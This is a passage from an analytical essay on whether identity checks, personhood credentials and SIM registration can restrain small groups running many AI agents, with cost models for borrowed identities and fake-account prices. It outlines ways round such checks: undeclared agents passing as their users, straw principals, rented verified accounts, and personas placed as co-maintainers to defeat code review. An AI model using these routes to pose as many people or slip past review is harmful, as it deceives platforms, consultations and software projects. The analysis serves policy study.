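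The growth is also weak evidence of how much work the agents do. Xia and colleagues examined 20 blockchain and AI projects and describe PAN Network as one of the few that explicitly implement ERC-8004. Of the 13 Ethereum standards they classify as directly about AI or agents, only two had become final. They caution that a standard's formal status does not measure its use, since developers already run many drafts in live systems.

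### Does everything pass through a bank in the end?

Even so, someone could argue that undeclared agents don't matter much, because money and goods must eventually pass through a bank, a card network, an app store or a delivery firm. These companies already know who many of their customers are, so governments could put the checks there and ignore how agents behave elsewhere.

The argument holds for schemes that make money from the public. Most fraud victims keep their savings in a bank, and a fraudster who takes payment in cryptocurrency usually wants ordinary money eventually. An exchange that verifies its customers can record who cashed out. Even some payments between private wallets depend on a company, because the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a given address. A ticket tout needs a ticket seller and buyers who can pay, and somebody who orders stolen goods needs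 a delivery address.

However, the intermediary checks only the customer, not the agents behind the customer. If the group transfers $1,000 from one bank account to an exchange, buys cryptocurrency and moves it to its own wallets, the bank records one ordinary transfer. That money can pay for requests by any number of agents. A straw principal can also open the account. The bank's check makes it harder for the group to move money but doesn't limit how many participants it can pose as.

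Other aims do not depend on any of the four intermediaries:

| Aim | Bank, card network, app store or delivery firm needed to carry it out? | Who could still check |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling tickets | Yes, usually to pay and receive money | Ticket seller, bank |
| Defrauding shoppers | Usually, to collect the money | Bank, cryptocurrency exchange |
| Swaying a public consultation | No | The body that runs it |
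| Harassing someone with 1,000 accounts | No | The platform |
| Gaining trust in an open-source software project | No | The project's maintainers, the site that hosts its code |
| Stealing secrets from a badly protected server | No, unless the group wants to sell them | The server's owner |

A group with these aims may still have bought a computer and an internet connection, but as an ordinary customer. Its internet provider knows who pays the bill but sees mostly encrypted traffic and has no obvious way to tell an agent's comments from a person's.

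The organisation that receives the comments, code or login attempts would have to run the checks for these aims. Large platforms can afford to do so. The volunteers who maintain a small but widely used piece of software may lack both the time and the money, and they often welcome contributors who give no real name. The maintainers can apply Loosemore's principle by requiring a second maintainer to review every change, whoever submits it. A patient group could get around this by having two of its personas accepted as maintainers.

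## Do the checks bind small groups or only raise their costs?

An identity check would restrain a small group for good only if five premises held:

1. The action the group wants to take has to pass a check.
2. Nobody can forge the credential that the check asks for.
3. The group cannot cheaply borrow other humans to pass it.
4. Services count their limits by person, not by account or agent.
5. The rules keep up as AI improves.

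Many actions face no effective check because an agent that doesn't identify itself can pass for its user. Forgery is not yet a practical problem, although the findings that US agencies announced in December 2026 cast doubt on some of the cryptography in use. Using other people's verified identities has been cheap, as Idena's pools and the trade in World accounts showed. Whether the checks bind small groups also depends on counting by person and keeping the rules up to date.

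A check can still be useful when people can be borrowed, but what matters then is whether five people can afford the price.

### Counting people instead of accounts

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had a rule of one agent per person, according to teiss, but did not enforce it. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company Wiz got into the site's exposed database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The agents were unevenly distributed among owners. Neowin mentions one security researcher who created more than 400,000 accounts because nothing limited registrations. If the 1.5 million include those accounts, the other owners averaged about 65 agents each.

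A personhood credential would let a site like Moltbook enforce its rule, but the site would still have to decide what to count. If a group has *m* people, each person may have *a* accounts and each account may take *b* actions a day, the group can take at most

*m* × *a* × *b*

actions a day. With five people and one account each, agents that post 1,000 times a day from every account still produce 5,000 posts. A cap of 20 posts per account would cut that to 100. In a vote, *b* is one by design, so limiting accounts is enough. In a discussion, it isn't.

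Adler and colleagues accept that someone could hand a verified account to an agent that spreads disinformation, but argue that the agent would reach far fewer people without other, seemingly independent accounts to amplify its posts. That is a good answer for platforms that rank posts by popularity, but it is weaker for private messages, because an agent can message a long list of people from a single account.

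Limits also apply only within each site. Five people could each keep one account on 200 forums and have agents run all 1,000 accounts. Capping the total would require linking each person's pseudonyms across sites, which would reduce their privacy. China's agent register comes closer to an overall count, but registration is voluntary.

Some platforms may not want to count people. Adler and colleagues mention speculation that platforms tolerate fake accounts because higher user numbers let them charge more for advertising. They also note that there is no standard way to compare how many AI-run accounts different platforms have, so outsiders cannot easily test that speculation.

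Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to strict limits for a different reason. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he argues that people need several accounts to keep parts of their lives separate, and that a government or employer can more easily force someone who has only one identity to reveal everything. He prefers a system in which *N* identities cost *N*². He reasons that somebody with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and gains ten times as much from each vote, so their advantage grows with the square of their resources.

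Suppose the first identity costs $1 under such a rule. One person who wants 1,000 identities pays 1,000², or $1 million. Five people who take 200 each pay 5 × 200², or $200,000. But if they recruit 995 others and everybody takes one identity, the fees total only $1,000, plus whatever the recruits charge. A rising price, like a strict limit, therefore depends on knowing which identities belong to the same person, and a group can get around both by recruiting other people.

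Buterin thinks a world with many issuers would come close to his ideal without anyone keeping a tally, because each additional form of ID takes more effort to get. Adler and colleagues favour a similar arrangement. It makes it harder for a person acting alone to collect extra identities, but it does much less to restrain a group that hires people who already have them.

### Whether the rules can keep up

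*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes making every identity solve a new task each period, one that only a human can do. If one person can solve at most *τ* tasks in the time allowed, *m* people can keep at most *mτ* identities active. The proof assumes that software almost never succeeds. If agents instead passed 90% of the tasks, as the best agent did in one test of CAPTCHAs on clean pages, about 900 of a group's 1,000 accounts would get through a round with no human help. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that newer models may be able to solve Idena's puzzles, which defeated bots during the period they studied.

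Checks can also become less effective for reasons that have little to do with AI. Some websites offer disposable phone numbers and show the incoming texts to anyone. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people were using these numbers to create fake accounts far more than in 2018, when researchers last measured the practice. The number of messages had grown from thousands a year to millions, and nearly 80% of those in the dataset contained a one-time code. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were still sending codes to these numbers.

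*Recruitment and Retention of Rural-Dwelling Young Adults* describes a small contest between bots and identity checks during a trial of a healthy-eating programme called Veg4Me. A researcher classed 279 of 536 sign-ups as fraudulent. After a first wave of bots in September 2023, the team added a password question that asked what colour a carrot is. The bots returned the next day, and all 46 responses in that wave were fraudulent. The team then required people to email for a password, and three days later it added two-factor authentication. Each new check also gave honest volunteers another step to complete.

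How well a site is protected depends on how long each check lasts and how quickly the site can replace it. If a check works for *L* months and takes *R* months to replace once it fails, the site is protected for *L*/(*L* + *R*) of the time. The Veg4Me team needed days to replace a check. Governments are slower, as the delays to the EU's wallets show. A check that lasts six months and takes 18 to replace would protect a site for a quarter of the time, unless work on the replacement began before the old check failed.

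Standards bodies do respond to new ways of defeating identity checks. In 2024, Adler and colleagues pointed to NIST guidance that suggested asking applicants to move their heads to prove that a video was live, though AI avatars could increasingly imitate such movements. NIST's current guidelines include controls against forged media.

Operators sometimes loosen a rule. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, limits how many relays (the servers that pass on its traffic) can share one internet address. In 2023, it raised the limit from two to eight. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) estimate that this made one attack 8% to 72% cheaper, depending on how much an address costs relative to a relay. The attack involves running a quarter of the servers that help users find hidden sites.

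The premise that rules will keep up with AI is most plausible for checks that rely on people's bodies and official records. Better AI could make it cheaper to find and manage people who can pass those checks, but a group would still have to pay them.

### Three kinds of aim

How much these checks matter to a group depends on its aim. Some aims require the appearance of many people, some require one person whom others can hold responsible, and some require only the AI's output.

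| What the aim needs | Examples | Effect of per-person limits | Effect of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many apparent people | Votes, comments, accounts | Force the group to recruit | Small if the site knows only pseudonyms |
| One accountable person | A bank account, a company | Almost none, since one is enough | Deters, unless a straw principal takes the risk |
| Only output | Software, research, one persuasive voice | None | None, as long as the group has nothing to hide |

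A limit of one comment per human directly obstructs a small group that wants to flood a consultation, because the group has to look like a crowd. The same kind of limit doesn't hinder a group that wants to open a company, since it needs only one director. That group may still be reluctant to give the director's real name, which a victim or prosecutor could use to pursue those responsible.

Groups that need only the work agents produce can pass every check honestly. Five people could each verify themselves with a cloud provider and run 2,000 agents that write software. A know-your-agent check would correctly show that the agents belong to these five people and are doing what they asked. A political writer could likewise publish under her own name and use agents to research each article and answer every reader. She needs only one account, and she can win real followers if people find her convincing.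 To restrain this kind of work, a government would have to limit something other than identities, such as access to models or computing power.

Many projects combine these aims. An investment fraud might use fake customers to praise the product and a bank account to collect the money, so a check on either the customers or the account could stop it. A campaign to sway a consultation faces only the first kind of check. An honest software company that uses agents to replace paid labour faces neither, and replacing paid labour may be where agents help a small group most.

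### What 1,000 borrowed people would cost

For aims that need a crowd, a simple model shows how the price builds up. Suppose a group wants to keep *n* identities active for *T* weeks. It pays *p* for each person who enrols and a weekly rent *r* for each active identity. Every week it loses a fraction *q* of the identities, because a site bans them or their owners take them back, and it recruits replacements. Over the whole period it loses *nqT* identities, so the total cost is

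*C* = *n*(1 + *qT*)*p* + *nrT*

If *p* = $34, *r* = $2 and *q* = 5%, a group that maintains 1,000 identities for a year enrols 1,000 people at the start and replaces 50 a week, or 2,600 over the year. Enrolling all 3,600 costs $122,400 and rent costs $104,000, for a total of $226,400. If the group lost no identities, the total would be $138,000.

These inputs are illustrative. The $34 is roughly the S$45 that workers in Singapore received for a World account and its tokens. The $2 is about the least that an Idena account earned per round in the later part of the period studied. The loss rate is a guess. The table changes one input at a time:

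| Change | Total cost | People enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| None | $226,400 | 3,600 |
| No losses | $138,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% lost each week | $491,600 | 11,400 |
| Rent of $14 a week | $850,400 | 3,600 |
| Enrolment price of $150 | $644,000 | 3,600 |
| Two weeks instead of a year | $41,400 | 1,100 |
| 100 identities instead of 1,000 | $22,640 | 360 |

The $150 in the table is what one RentAHuman listing offered for a verified account on a financial platform. *SoK* (2023), a paper that prices identities under several kinds of check, puts a fake ID at $200. If fake IDs passed the checks, the group would pay no rent and need no recruits, but at the same loss rate it would spend $720,000 in a year.

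Dividing the total by *nT* gives the weekly cost of each identity:

*c* = *p*/*T* + *qp* + *r*

With the original inputs this is $0.65 + $1.70 + $2, or about $4.35. Only the first term shrinks as the campaign gets longer. This is why Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, object to defences that charge only when someone creates an identity. Over a long enough period, the weekly cost they impose falls towards zero. To impose a lasting cost, a site has to keep catching false accounts, which raises *q*, or keep asking the person to come back, which raises *r*.

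Maleki and colleagues propose requiring each identity to regularly finish a fresh calculation by a shared deadline. Extra processors cannot speed up any single calculation. In their tests, one processor core could keep one identity active per period, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message. A group would therefore need more machines to run more identities at once, but not more people. Maleki and colleagues put the cost at under one cent per identity per month, so 1,000 identities would cost less than $10 a month. A group that already rents computers for its agents would hardly notice the expense.

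At $4.35 a week per identity, a fraud that brings in $3 per account would lose money. A political group with $20,000 for the year could afford about 88 identities, enough to be a nuisance in a small online community but unlikely to sway a national consultation. So a high enough price restrains a group that has little money, although it doesn't make any attack impossible.

The same price restrains a rich organisation less. The $4.2 million that Broadband for America spent on its net neutrality campaign would have bought about 101,000 two-week identities at $41.40 each. The check would have cut the campaign from 8.5 million comments to 101,000, which is still a very large number of false supporters. The price would probably have risen as recruiters ran out of willing people.

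Buterin doubts that fees of this size do much to limit abuse. His example is the $8 a month Twitter once charged for its verification mark, which he considers too low to have made a serious difference. At that price, 1,000 accounts would have cost $96,000 a year. He gives no measurements. A fee also differs from a personhood check because one rich buyer can pay for many accounts without involving anyone else.

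The model leaves out the difficulty of relying on so many recruits, which may be the group's biggest problem. Once a site has banned a person's credential, that person cannot enrol there again, so each replacement has to be somebody new. Any of the 3,600 recruits could report the scheme. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 3%. At one in 10,000, it is about 70%. A group of five that depends on 3,600 other people is no longer small, and it faces a large organisation's problems with secrecy, discipline and pay.

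Still, recruits expose a group only if they know something useful and somebody with the power to act listens to them. A worker who sold an account to a man in a shopping mall can describe him but cannot name the five people who later rented the account from him. Idena's members noticed signs of hidden pools but could not stop them. The model also leaves out recruiters' fees, bulk discounts, and sellers who take the money and reclaim the identity.

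### What fake accounts cost now

Prices for weaker checks are easier to find. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks what vendors charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. A script collects the prices and the number of verifications on offer, and the index gives more weight to prices at which more verifications are available. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

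The University of Cambridge published these averages for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 1,000:

| Country | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

These are asking prices, and some verifications fail, so a working account costs more. Even so, a phone check is far cheaper to pass than a personhood check. With *p* = $0.26, no rent and the same 5% loss rate, the model gives $936 for 1,000 accounts over a year, less than 0.5% of the $226,400 for borrowed people.

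The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia, more than ten times the American level, to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The comparison cannot show how much each contributes, but it suggests that making phone numbers harder to get raises the price of fake accounts.

But buyers can often use phone numbers from countries with looser rules. Someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to comment on an American election, and few readers will notice. Strict rules in Japan therefore do little to protect Japanese users of Facebook. They help more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other people can see which country a number comes from. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on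 Facebook or Instagram. This fits their explanation that influence campaigns need local numbers on the messaging apps, but they inferred the buyers' motives from the timing.

The same displacement followed Russia's recent ban on registering accounts for others. By September 2025, vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the researchers plan to use it as a test once it is in force.

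### What compulsory SIM registration achieved

Many governments require people to show identification before they can use a prepaid SIM card. This is one of the closest precedents for tying a cheap digital resource to a named person across a whole population. The results are poor evidence for or against such requirements, mainly because most published figures compare crime before and after a law with no comparison group.

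Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. An official assessment had found that it had not helped prevent, investigate or prosecute the associated crimes, according to a 2013 industry report that Statewatch quotes. Cerillion, a software vendor, writes that extortion rose by 40% while the rule was in force. In the Philippines, police reported 42.9% less cybercrime after registration took full effect, according to the Manila Bulletin. Crime could have changed for other reasons in both countries, so neither figure establishes the effect of the law.

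The laws also created a trade in registered cards. Rappler reports that the first arrests under the Philippine law involved 100 SIM cards in fictitious names, which police linked to a mobile wallet app. In Malaysia, police arrested seven people in June 2022 for allegedly activating prepaid cards with other people's personal data. A group of five that needs a few untraceable numbers can buy such cards or ask someone else to register them.

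Nigeria went further and linked SIM cards to its national identity number. Kidnapping remained widespread. HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria’s Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage* cites an official household survey in which 65% of kidnap victims had to pay a ransom, at an average of ₦2.67 million. The survey does not show whether there would have been more kidnappings without the link. Danjuma Muhammad, a security expert, suggested to HumAngle that the security agencies had failed to use the data. If so, Nigeria's experience is weak evidence of what tracing could achieve when agencies do use it.

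Tanzania collects mobile subscribers' biometric data. ENACT (2020), a project on organised crime in Africa, found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime, though it accepted that biometric records may help with monitoring mobile payments. It also criticised Tanzania's law for not requiring operators to deregister people promptly when they die, which leaves their details available to criminals.

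The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, has said for years that there is no empirical evidence that mandatory SIM registration directly affects crime, for example in a 2013 white paper and in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016). Its members have to carry out the registration, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The lack of evidence also doesn't show that registration has no effect. A better study could compare countries that introduced the rule at different times, or track the price of fake accounts before and after each law, which is now possible with the Cambridge index.

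The Cambridge prices are more informative about small groups than the crime figures, because they measure what an extra account costs, while a national crime rate also reflects policing, poverty and other factors. Together, the prices and crime figures are consistent with the view that registration makes identities more expensive but does not reliably stop people from getting them for crime.

### Who pays most for compliance

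Some of the cost of a check is fixed. A company that must register its agents, keep records and answer auditors may need much the same software and legal advice whether it has five staff or 5,000. If these cost $20,000 a year, that is $4,000 per person in the small company and $4 in the large one.

Staff numbers are a misleading measure for groups that use agents, however. If five people and their agents earn $10 million a year, $20,000 is 0.2% of their revenue, compared with 20% for an ordinary shop that takes in $100,000. Fixed costs weigh most on those who produce little, and a small group that produces as much as a large organisation can spread them just as widely. Agents can also do some of the paperwork. A group that ignores the rules pays nothing unless somebody catches it, so heavy fixed costs may hurt honest small businesses more than the groups that the checks are supposed to restrain.

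Charging for identities can have a similarly perverse effect, as Maleki and colleagues show with phone-verification prices from 2013 and 2014. An honest user who wanted one account could buy a verification code for 14 cents. An attacker could buy a SIM card for 42 cents and use it for five accounts, at 8.4 cents per account. Raising the price of codes by one cent would have raised only the honest user's cost. Limiting each number to three accounts would have raised the attacker's total cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 without changing the honest user's cost, although it might have hurt families who share a number.

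Identity checks can exclude people without documents even if they are able to pay. Privacy International notes that registration rules often prevent the poorest people and undocumented migrants from getting a SIM card, and that operators may pass their costs on to customers. A well-funded group can hire someone with the right papers, but a person who only wants a phone may be unable to do so.

Per-person limits favour large organisations in another way. A company with 5,000 employees can email them all to ask for comments on a proposed law, and every one of them will pass a personhood check. A group of five people can submit only five comments, even if their arguments are better, and they are cheating if they recruit 995 strangers to add more. The check doesn't show how many employees agreed with the comment they submitted and how many were afraid to refuse.
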